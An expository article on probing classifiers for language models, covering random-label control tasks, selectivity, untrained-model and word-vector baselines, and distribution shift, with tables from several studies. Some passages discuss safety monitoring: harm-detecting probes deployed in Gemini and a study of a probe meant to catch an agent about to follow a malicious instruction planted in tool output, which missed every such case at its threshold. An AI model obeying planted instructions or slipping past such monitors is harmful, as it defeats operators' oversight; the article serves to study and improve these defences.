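# Control tasks and baselines for probing studies: avoiding false positives and false negatives when the data shift

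## What a probe shows, and the two ways a study can be wrong

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal activations, while the network stays fixed. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request. Probing began around 2015 in natural language processing, where researchers wanted to know what opaque systems had learned about grammar. Probes are now also used to flag harmful requests using little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

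A few hundred labelled examples can be enough to train a probe, but interpreting its score is harder. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines an experiment that yields a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and compared with what.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. This vector is the token's representation at that layer. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 entries.

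Belinkov writes f for the model under study, f_l(x) for the representation that layer l produces for an input x, and g for the probe, which predicts a property z from f_l(x). The researcher trains the probe on a separate dataset of inputs labeled for z and scores it on held-out examples. The score therefore depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the model and its training data, and any of the four can be the source of a surprising score.

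Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a compact example. The probes there separate harmful from harmless requests, using XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts whose writers put the same alarming words on both sides: "How can I kill a Python process?" against "How can I kill a person?" For each prompt Tsatsos records the activations at one layer, averages them over the last eight tokens, rescales each coordinate to a common spread and fits a logistic regression. The result is a weight vector w and an offset b, and the score of a prompt with activations x is

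s = w·x + b.

A score above zero means that the probe's probability for "unsafe" is above one half. Because the probe is linear, its score depends only on how far x lies along the direction w, so moving x at right angles to w does not change the score.

A multi-layer probe, or MLP probe (for multi-layer perceptron), puts one or more hidden layers between the activations and the score. With one hidden layer, the score is A₁·ReLU(A₂x), where A₁ and A₂ are learned matrices and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The ReLU lets the probe fit boundaries that a linear probe can't. For example, it can give a high score when exactly one of two features is present and a low score when both are. But this flexibility also lets the probe compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

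Accuracy, the usual measure of success, is the share of test inputs that the probe labels correctly. It depends on where the threshold sits and on how common each class is: on XSTest a rule that answers "safe" every time is right 56% of the time. The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

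AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

Suppose two unsafe prompts score 1.2 and 0.3, and three safe ones score 0.5, −0.4 and −1.0. The unsafe prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs of one unsafe and one safe prompt, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

### Four claims that one score is used to support

Researchers have taken a good probe score as evidence that the information is present in the representation, that it is easy to extract, that the model uses it, or that the probe will work as a detector on new data. Each of these claims needs different evidence, but Belinkov found that researchers describe them with words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability", often without defining them.

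Presence is the weakest of them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) defines it as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the property, and concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can build. To support presence, a study needs a score that beats chance on held-out data and that the probe could not have reached without the representation. But the same paper shows that if different sentences get different vectors, a language model's representations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the raw sentence does, because processing a sentence cannot add information about it and distinct vectors ensure that none is lost. Presence therefore seems to establish little about the model itself. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) notes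 that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A strong enough decoder can identify objects from the retina's activity, but that doesn't mean the retina recognises objects.

This is why many studies instead measure how easily information can be extracted. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) treats this aim as what distinguishes probes from ordinary classifiers, whose users want only the highest performance. The evidence is either the success of a deliberately simple probe or a measure that penalizes complexity, such as minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. Linear probes are the common choice, on the reasoning that later layers could easily read out a linear feature. Ivanova and colleagues doubt that this reasoning holds in general, because most transformations between layers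 are nonlinear, and a model may well use information that a linear probe cannot find.

Finding a property in a model's vectors with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They used only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from the vectors of one such encoder with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same encoder trained on equally many ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing.

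Evidence of use has to come from intervention. In amnesic probing, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe among other causal methods, the researcher removes from a representation h its component along the probe's direction w,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and then measures how the model's behaviour changes. A marked change suggests that the model relied on what went missing, provided the deletion did not damage other information along the way. If nothing changes, the model may simply hold the same information elsewhere. Experiments with interventions have not all pointed in one direction. Belinkov recounts one in which adjusting representations with a probe's gradients improved a language model's handling of subject–verb agreement, and another in which deleting easily decoded properties did not necessarily do much harm to word prediction. More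 recently Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that the features lying closest to a truth probe's direction need not be the ones that drive a model's answers.

The detector claim is about decisions on individual inputs, and neither accuracy on old data nor AUROC settles it. Take the five scores above and subtract 2 from each. The ranking is the same and the AUROC is still 0.83, yet at a threshold of zero the probe now misses both unsafe prompts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, met a real case of good ranking with useless alarms. The probe there read the activations of an AI agent that had just taken in a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. It reached an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold fixed beforehand to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in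 which the agent did so at least once. (Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the sample as too small for a verdict.)

To claim that a probe works as a detector, researchers need to choose a threshold on separate data, measure error rates at that threshold on new inputs, and count false alarms in the unit the operator cares about. A 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks of a harmless task, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases, the chance that more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it is 0.95^m, so the operator needs at least 59 cases to bring that chance below 5%.

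### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a conclusion that the representation encodes the target property (the property being studied) when it does not. A false negative is a conclusion that the representation does not encode the property when it does.

Much of the literature also uses "false positive" and "false negative" for a probe's mistakes on single inputs. Those are better called false alarms, when the probe flags an input that lacks the property, and misses, when it passes over one that has it. The number of these mistakes doesn't determine whether the study's conclusion is correct. If every harmful prompt in a dataset contains the word "bomb" and no harmless one does, a probe that detects only the word will make no false alarms or misses, but a study that concludes that the model represents harm will still be a false positive. Conversely, a probe with many misses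 may be detecting the right property from a noisy signal.

### Rival explanations and the controls that test them

A control protects a study from either error by making a comparison whose result is predictable if a rival explanation is true. For example, if a harm probe merely detects keywords, a classifier that sees only the text should do about as well. On XSTest, the best text classifier that Tsatsos tried had an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes had 0.878 to 0.931, so keywords of that sort cannot fully explain the probes' performance there. Without a specific rival explanation, it is hard to say what a baseline result rules out.

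A high probe score has several possible explanations besides the model having learned the property. The probe may have learned the task by itself. Given enough labelled words, it can memorise that "table" is a noun from any vector that identifies the word. Tasks with random labels measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. Because the model computes its representations from the text, a probe will also succeed if the words alone nearly determine the property, whether or not the model has done anything useful with them. Comparisons with untrained models and plain word vectors address this.

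The remaining alternative explanation is that the probe detected a feature that correlates with the property in the data, not the property itself. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, discusses probes meant to reveal whether a model was trained on certain texts. Several benchmarks take the "seen" texts from before a cut-off date and the "unseen" ones from after it, so the two sets differ in topic and style, and earlier work had shown that a classifier with no access to the model can tell them apart. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with early truth probes, which failed even on negated statements. This suggested that they had found a correlate of truth in their training data.

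The stand-in can also be another property of the model's own processing. Some researchers probe a model partway through its written reasoning to test whether its final answer is already fixed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) looks at positions just before the model mentions a candidate answer. On two of its benchmarks, it finds that the candidate about to appear is a strong competing explanation for the probe's results. On a third, the final answer is the dominant explanation.

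Each of these factors has a counterpart that can lower a score. For example, a probe may be too weak to read information that is present, rather than powerful enough to learn the task itself. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe predicting whether a reasoning model would solve a problem reached an AUROC of 0.64, and an MLP probe on the same target reached 0.76. Relying on the linear probe alone would have meant underestimating what the activations contain. Barez and colleagues list treating low accuracy as evidence that information is absent among the improper uses of probing.

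A comparison can also be too strict. If the baseline carries the property, subtracting its score removes part of what the study is looking for. On one task in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the language model BERT held at most 12% more information than vectors that give each word the same representation in every context. That figure measures what context adds, not the total that BERT encodes. A single faulty comparison can produce both false positives and false negatives. In simulations, Braun tested a procedure that assumed superficial differences between two sets of texts are equally readable at every layer, and so counted any rise with depth as a sign of memorisation. When the differences became more readable with depth, the procedure reported memorisation in 72% of the runs that contained none. When they became less readable, it lost all power to detect memorisation.

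The last counterpart is that the data changed between training and testing.

### When the test data differ from the training data

A distribution shift occurs when the data on which a rule must work differ systematically from the data on which it was learned. For example, someone who learns in winter to recognise open shops by their lit windows will make mistakes in June, when open shops leave their lights off. For probes, the shift may be in the topic, the language, the length of the prompts or how the prompts were written. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for the proficiency of language learners lost 37.9% of their performance on texts from other collections, and argues that the probes had relied on cues such as language and topic.

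A shift makes false negatives more likely because a probe's score can fall for more than one reason. The representation may lack the property in the new data, or it may still encode the property in a form that the old probe does not fit. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, on short prompts only. It missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks buried in very long prompts. A reference probe of the same kind, trained on data that included long prompts, missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, which shows that the representations still encoded the information the first probe missed.

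Testing on unfamiliar data also creates a new way to get false positives, since a good result looks like proof that the probe detects the intended property, when the new data may just contain the same misleading cue. Tsatsos tested the XSTest probes on prompts from two other collections. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign. Without this third group, the probes' ability to detect harm would seem to have transferred fairly well.

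## Control tasks with random labels, and when they mislead

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a second task with random answers to measure how far a probe can get by memorising words. They reasoned that only the probe could learn these answers, because the language model could not have learned them in training. Researchers still use the method in 2026, often in altered form, but the reasoning behind it has turned out to be partly wrong. A control task can expose a spurious result, but it can also make a sound one look bad.

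### One random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang probed for parts of speech in ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. They used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

To build the control, they drew a tag at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary. They followed the tags' real frequencies, so that if 13% of the words in running text are singular nouns, any given word had a 13% chance of becoming one. The word then kept its tag everywhere. If the draw made "run" a preposition, "run" counted as a preposition in "a morning run" and in "they run" alike. With C(v) for the tag drawn for word v, the control label of the i-th word x_i in a sentence is

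y_i = C(x_i),

and the rest of the sentence has no influence on it. A fresh probe of the same kind then learns these labels from the same ELMo vectors, and the researcher scores it on held-out sentences. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The control is informative because each word always gets the same random tag. Earlier researchers had given every example its own random label to show that large neural networks can memorise pure noise. Those labels follow no rule, so a network that has memorised them still does no better than chance on new examples. In Hewitt and Liang's task, a probe that has memorised "preposition" as the tag for "run" will also tag "run" correctly in new sentences, so its held-out accuracy shows how much it has memorised.

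This only works for words that occurred in the training sentences. If they make up a share s of the test text, and guessing gives accuracy c on the rest, the best accuracy to expect on the control task is

ceiling = s + (1 − s)·c.

When no test word occurred in training, the ceiling on control-task accuracy drops to chance. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. They left out control tasks because they had kept each word to a single part of the data, so memorised words could not help their probes.

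Hewitt and Liang built a second control for a harder task, in which the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically. In "the old dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". The possible answers are positions in the sentence, and their number changes with its length, so Hewitt and Liang could not give each word a fixed label. Instead, they randomly assigned each word a rule that attaches it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word.

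The table gives their results in percent for probes without special limits on size. The MLPs have 1,000 units in each hidden layer. For pairs of words, the counterpart of a linear probe is the bilinear probe, which scores each pair with a single matrix.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
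| Part of speech, MLP with two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, MLP with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency, MLP with two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The running text of the paper credits the bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7. That figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training.)

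The linear probe and the smaller MLP differ by a tenth of a percentage point on real tags but by more than 21 points on random tags. The MLP could memorise almost all the random tag assignments, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags alone doesn't show how much of that performance came from ELMo. The linear probe can also memorise many of the assignments, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right. Comparing selectivity between the tagging and attachment tasks is riskier, because three attachment rules are presumably easier to memorise than 45 tags.

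### Which limits on the probe raised selectivity

Hewitt and Liang then tried to make their probes memorise less without losing accuracy on the real tags. Shrinking the hidden layer worked best. Cutting the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its accuracy on real tags was still 97.2%, so selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. A similar restriction on the linear probe's weight matrix raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered its real accuracy by 0.2 points.

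Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of the full 39,832 also helped with parts of speech. A probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a long list of exceptions, so a small training set hurts memorising more. On the dependency task, however, the same cut considerably reduced accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was more useful there. It raised the smaller MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 1.8 points.

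Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, mostly failed to improve selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the larger MLP's selectivity on parts of speech from 4.2 to 3.4. This is probably because dropout is meant to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data, and the control task has little such gap, since a memorised tag is just as correct in a new sentence. Early stopping made little difference on parts of speech but helped the MLPs on the dependency task.

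### Random labels that keep the right structure

Later descriptions of the method often leave out the rule that a word gets the same label every time it occurs. Barez and colleagues, for instance, define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This definition can still describe the original design if the inputs are words that recur, but the control measures something else if each input occurs only once.

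Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, show what happens in that case. Their probes read the vectors of two country names and predicted whether the countries share a border. For the control, they randomly shuffled the answers among the pairs, trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. The real probes scored between 81% and 87%, and the control probes between 49% and 52%. Memorising the training pairs did not help the control probes on the test pairs. Selectivity was therefore accuracy minus chance, and would have been much the same for a probe that could memorise far more.

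*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that combine vision and language, describes a similar control that gives each multiple-choice question a fixed random letter from A to D and retrains the probe on these letters. The study scores its probes by cross-validation, so each test question is new to the probe, and memorization should not raise the control score far above 25%. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels but keeps the true labels on the test data, to check whether the score depends on a real link between vectors and labels. These shuffles are worth running because a control score well above chance would reveal a leak between training and test data, but they provide little evidence about how much of a task the probe could have learned by itself.

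A control can also expose a scoring rule that is too lenient. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could recover the colour of an object from a model's activations. An answer counted as correct if it was among the probe's ten best guesses, although the task has only about eight colours. A probe for one Llama model reached 82.4% on the real labels and 88.2% on the control, and the control matched or beat the real score in all six models. Probes could evidently score well by ranking the usual colours first, whatever the object. Accuracy alone would have made all six results successes, but the study counted them as null because it had set a minimum selectivity before reaching its verdicts.

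Some studies have kept the name "selectivity" and changed the arithmetic. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) divides the difference by the control accuracy, and suggests that values above 0.5 show real linguistic structure. On Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech figures this gives 0.37 for the linear probe and 0.05 for the smaller MLP. But the threshold has no fixed meaning. In a two-way task with the control at 50%, a probe needs 75% to reach 0.5, while in a ten-way task with the control at 10%, it needs only 15%. For predicting numbers such as coordinates, Liétard and colleagues used the share of the control's error that the real probe removes,

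error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task).

Applying this to the same part-of-speech figures would give 0.90 for the linear probe and 0.63 for the MLP, a difference that looks far smaller than 26.0 against 4.5. A selectivity figure is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the two scores used to calculate it.

Random labels can test a rival explanation only if they preserve the regularity that the probe may have exploited. The obvious candidate is word identity for parts of speech, and often position for labels that change along a sequence. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on strings of brackets and probed them for the nesting depth at each point. Position alone partly predicts depth, which is always 1 after the first bracket and even after an even number of brackets. Shuffling individual labels would destroy this pattern,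 and the real probe would then get credit for it. Jiang instead reassigned the whole series of depths from one string to another. The control probes got about 24% right, which is what position alone gives, compared with 9% for a blind guess among 11 depths. The real probes reached 100%, so position could account for only a small part of their success.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use two such controls to answer different questions. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied the activations from one point in this reasoning into a second run, in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the copied state "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. On average, 17% of the states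 in Llama 3.1 8B were recovering. Mehrafarin and Konstas then trained linear probes to predict this label from the state, with no question appearing in both the training and test data.

Earlier work found that states near the beginning of a chain recover the answer more often. A probe could therefore do well by detecting a state's position in the chain and predicting the success rate at that position.

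Suppose that ten chains have a state at position 40 and that three of these states are recovering. The "origin control" draws one random label for position 40, with the task's overall success rate as the probability of "recovering", and gives that label to all ten states. A probe can solve this control only by identifying the position, just as Hewitt and Liang's probes could solve theirs only by identifying the word. The "within-position control" keeps three recovering labels at position 40 but assigns them to three of the ten chains at random. The success rate at each position is unchanged, but the labels no longer depend on which chain a state belongs to.

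The table gives the mean AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks, at one layer of each model.

| Labels used to train and test the probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control: one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control: real labels shuffled at each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Selectivity for Llama is 0.221 against the origin control and 0.284 against the within-position control; for Qwen it is 0.197 and 0.263. The origin control shows that the states reveal their position well enough for a linear probe to attach arbitrary labels to it. The within-position control shows that this position information would not have helped much with the real task, because knowing the success rate at each position raises a probe's score only from 0.5 to about 0.55.

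Results on individual tasks differ from the averages. On a multi-step arithmetic task, Llama's probe reached 0.879, but the within-position control reached about 0.70, so position alone accounted for a fair amount of the probe's performance. On a causal judgement task, Qwen's probe reached only 0.524, with selectivities of −0.021 and 0.042, which is no evidence that a linear probe can decode anything there.

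Both controls account only for position. States at the same position can still differ in other ways, such as whether the model has just written down an intermediate result. Random labels in general also leave some cues uncontrolled. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong. The imaginary harm probe that detects only the word "bomb" would do badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high.

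### A lookup table solves the control task

An early and thorough critique came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They agreed that probing needs controls but objected to this one, first because it gives a word the same tag in every context. Real words are ambiguous. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", so a probe needs some information about the sentence to tell the two apart. In the control task "love" always has the same tag, which makes the task easier than the real one in an important respect and unlike anything in natural language.

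It is so simple that the best solution involves no learned parameters at all. A lookup table can store the tag of every word in the training text and return the most frequent tag for any word it lacks. Its accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − u·e,

where u is the share of test words that never occurred in training and e is the error rate of always guessing the most frequent tag. Suppose the test text has 10,000 words, of which 300 are new, and that the most frequent tag covers 13% of them. Then u = 0.03 and e = 0.87, and the table gets 1 − 0.03 × 0.87 = 97.4% right. This is Hewitt and Liang's ceiling reached by another route, since 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.13 is also 97.4%. A probe that did as well as the table on the control and tagged real words with 97.2% accuracy would have a selectivity of −0.2, however much grammar the vectors contained.

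Pimentel and colleagues also questioned why researchers should penalise probes for memorising. Knowing a language partly means having memorised its words, because nobody can deduce from a general rule that "table" is a noun. A researcher who picks the probe with the highest selectivity therefore picks one that memorises poorly, even though the task partly requires memorisation.

There is an obvious answer to this, which is that the study is about the model. If the probe has to memorise a dictionary from the labelled data, the dictionary is in the probe and not in the model. But Pimentel and colleagues reject the division between what a probe learns and what a representation encodes. They define encoding as mutual information, and any probe q gives a lower bound on it:

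I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Here T is the tag, R the representation, H(T) the uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at the vector, and H_q(T | R) the uncertainty that remains given the probe's predictions, measured by the probe's average loss. For English, H(T) is 3.61 bits. The best of 50 probes trained on BERT vectors left 0.23 bits, so those vectors hold at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe would leave more uncertainty and give a lower, less accurate estimate, so limiting the probe to stop it from memorising can only make the estimate worse.

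The two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same errors. Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP often mistook the singular proper noun "Systems", in company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", for a plural one, and that the linear probe did so less often. They suggested that the MLP was flexible enough to combine separate signals for proper names and plural endings into a distinction that ELMo's vectors didn't make. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so anyone relying on the more selective linear probe would misjudge the vectors more often.

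Which side is right depends on the claim under test. If the claim is that a representation contains a property, the bound justifies using the strongest probe, and selectivity is irrelevant. If the claim is that the property is easy to extract, a probe's capacity to memorise matters, because a powerful probe may succeed even when the property is very hard to extract. Even then, as the lookup table shows, a small gap between real and control accuracy may mean only that the control was easy. Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing control tasks with "control functions", which compare the representation with a version of itself deliberately stripped of information.

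### Prompting GPT-2, and the part the representation plays

Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that only the probe can learn random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, had trouble with this method when they tried to do without a separate probe. They gave the 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question, and had the model predict a symbol that stood for the word's tag. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, placed before the text to steer the model towards the task.

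They compared this with two ordinary probes, an MLP and a logistic regression, and repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters. A method that mostly detects what the model has learned should fail on the random copy. They also built a control task that gives each word one random tag. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained copy | Random tags, untrained copy |
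|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

By selectivity, prompting is the worst of the three methods and logistic regression is by far the best. On the untrained copy, where lower accuracy is better, prompting does best and the MLP does worst. Prompting scored 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most frequent tag, while logistic regression reached 38.8% and the MLP 47.9%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for grammatical phrases, named entities and semantic roles (who did what to whom). On named entities, for example, prompting on the untrained copy matched the majority guess at 15.9%, while the MLP reached 35.9%. A fifth task, identifying which words refer to the same thing, did not distinguish the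 methods because all three defaulted to the majority answer.

The scores on random tags explain the contradiction. If they reflected the probe alone, they would stay the same when the trained model gives way to the untrained copy. Instead the MLP lost 24 points, logistic regression lost 13 and prompting lost almost everything. Control accuracy is a joint product of the probe and the representation. (Hewitt and Liang's own figures had already implied as much, since one and the same kind of probe had different control scores on ELMo's two layers and on an untrained network.)

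This is because a probe must complete two steps to give the right random tag for "table". It must first identify the word from its vector, then retrieve the tag it stored for that word. The second step depends on the probe, but the first depends on how easily the word can be identified from the vector.

When two representations both encode part of speech perfectly, the richer one can have lower selectivity. In an imaginary example, the first representation records only a word's part of speech. A probe can read the real tags from it perfectly, but the representation doesn't distinguish "table" from "chair", so the probe does little better than chance on the control task, with some help from very common words such as "the", and selectivity is high. The second representation records part of speech just as clearly and also has a separate entry for every word in the vocabulary. Even a linear probe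 can then give each word its own weight and learn any set of tags, so it reaches the highest possible accuracy on the control task too, and selectivity is close to zero.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, where they used selectivity to track when various properties became readable across 19 saved stages of training in two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Selectivity was negative at every stage in both models for the distance and direction from a word to the word it depends on, and for the number of steps from a word to the root of the sentence's grammatical tree. Wang and colleagues explain that random tags are easy to learn because a linear probe can easily read a word's identity from the vectors, whereas these two properties depend on the sentence around the word.

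Selectivity for the two properties rose steadily during training, while control scores in general hardly moved. The real probes must therefore have improved, which suggests that something in the vectors was becoming easier to read. A researcher who required positive selectivity would instead have concluded that neither model encodes the properties. The negative values mainly show that word identity was easier to read than the properties. They don't prove that the properties are present or absent, and Wang and colleagues advise caution with their other results for the two.

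Li and colleagues' conclusion that prompting learns little by itself also needs some qualification. They infer it from the untrained copy, but on the trained model prompting got 74% of the random tags right, more than either probe, so a prefix can teach trained GPT-2 an arbitrary dictionary. The prefix works by steering the network's layers, and a network with random parameters may have nothing useful to steer. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and concede that their method still has trained parameters that could learn the task. The untrained copy may therefore understate how much prompting can learn, just as the control task may overstate how much an ordinary probe learns alone.

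The comparison between the two ordinary probes is also flawed, because logistic regression used only GPT-2's last layer while the MLP used a learned mixture of all twelve. Some of the 21-point gap on random tags could come from the earlier layers, where a word's identity may be easier to find, rather than from the MLP's larger capacity.

### What a selective probe can leave unread

Choosing a probe by its selectivity tends to favour small and linear ones, which can be a mistake when the model stores a property in a form that a linear probe can't read. In Hewitt and Liang's dependency task, for example, the bilinear probe was the most selective, but the MLP with two hidden layers found the right word 4.9 percentage points more often. After Hewitt and Liang tuned both probes for selectivity, the MLP was still ahead, at 92.8% against 91.0%. They concluded that ELMo contains some information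 about sentence structure that a bilinear probe can't read.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, likewise, logistic regression was the most selective method on parts of speech but scored lowest, 4.5 points behind the MLP. On grammatical phrases it was almost 11 points behind, though this may again be partly because it used only the last layer. A study that reported only its most selective probe would have underestimated GPT-2 on both tasks.

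Running a larger probe alongside the small one guards against this. Jiang used a linear probe and an MLP to look for the type of the innermost open bracket in networks that had learned to predict either that type or only the nesting depth. In Mamba networks trained on the type, the linear probe reached 80% accuracy and the MLP 85%. In transformers trained on whether depth was above or below a cut-off, the linear probe reached 56% and the MLP 53%, with chance at 50%. Because the MLP also scored close to chance, it is less likely that these transformers encoded the bracket type in a form that the linear probe missed.

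Hewitt and Liang could fairly reply that they never meant selectivity to replace accuracy. They wrote that it "puts linguistic task accuracy in context with the probe's capacity to memorize", and they presented it as a complement to comparisons with untrained networks. They also accepted that a researcher might prefer an MLP for the dependency task because it can extract non-linear features. Much of the criticism does not apply to this more modest use of selectivity. But their paper also states that a good probe should be selective, and they chose the settings of their recommended probes by that standard, so the critics were responding to a position the paper does take.

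The control score is more useful reported alongside the accuracy than subtracted from it. The MLP on ELMo scored 97.3% on part-of-speech tagging and 92.8% on the control task, which shows that this probe, with these vectors, could have reached a very high score by memorising, but not that it did. The MLP may have used part-of-speech information already present in the vectors, and its control score would have been the same. To find out, a researcher has to change the vectors and keep the probe, for example by training the same MLP on vectors from a network that has never learned any language.

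## Untrained models and word vectors as baselines

A baseline representation is a set of vectors that ought to lack the property under study. The researcher trains the same kind of probe with the same labels on both the baseline and the model's vectors, then compares the scores. If the baseline does equally well, the model's score alone is no evidence that the model learned the property. In practice, few baselines lack the property altogether, and a strong baseline can make it look as if a model learned nothing when it did learn something.

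### What each baseline tests

An untrained copy of the model, with the same layers but random weights, tests whether the architecture and the probe could have produced the score on their own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead salmon. It reports a similar result for a randomly initialised BERT, where a simple probe predicted sentiment with "nontrivial" accuracy from the activations on 300 sentences of film reviews. The paper describes this as an easy case, because a standard correction for multiple comparisons removes the effect. Its greater concern is effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network.

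Chance can be too low a baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful features in the individual dimensions of a model's activations, using a score where guessing gets 0.5. Trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B scored 0.80, 0.76 and 0.84, and untrained copies scored 0.61, 0.60 and 0.68. About half of Mistral's lead over chance was therefore present without training. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers.

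Researchers can also randomise only part of a model. If they keep the trained word vectors and randomise the layers above, the comparison shows what training added in those layers. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains the baseline's word vectors and output layer on the probing task, while the layers between them stay random. This baseline is harder to beat because it can learn some of the task. The paper calls information "decodable" if a probe can extract it from the frozen model, and "emergent" from pre-training only if the model also beats the baseline.

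A model's own embedding layer, or layer zero, gives a token the same vector in every sentence, so probing it tests whether the word alone is enough to predict the property. This baseline is uninformative when its score has to be at chance, as when the probe reads the last token and every prompt ends in the same one. Static word vectors such as fastText also ignore the sentence, but they come from a separate, simpler system. They test whether statistics about which words occur together are enough to predict the property without a language model.

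*World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies this last test to a well-known finding. Probes can recover places' coordinates and people's death years from language models, which some researchers took as a sign that the models had formed internal maps of the world. Averaged word vectors explain about half the variance in both. Static vectors that distinguish entities with the same name explain 79% of the variance in coordinates, as much as Pythia-2.8B, and 80% of the variance in death years, as much as Llama-2-7B. The paper notes that language models do better than this baseline overall, and it does not conclude that they lack world models. It asks researchers to report how large the advantage is and whether it reflects a finer version of what word associations provide or a different structure.

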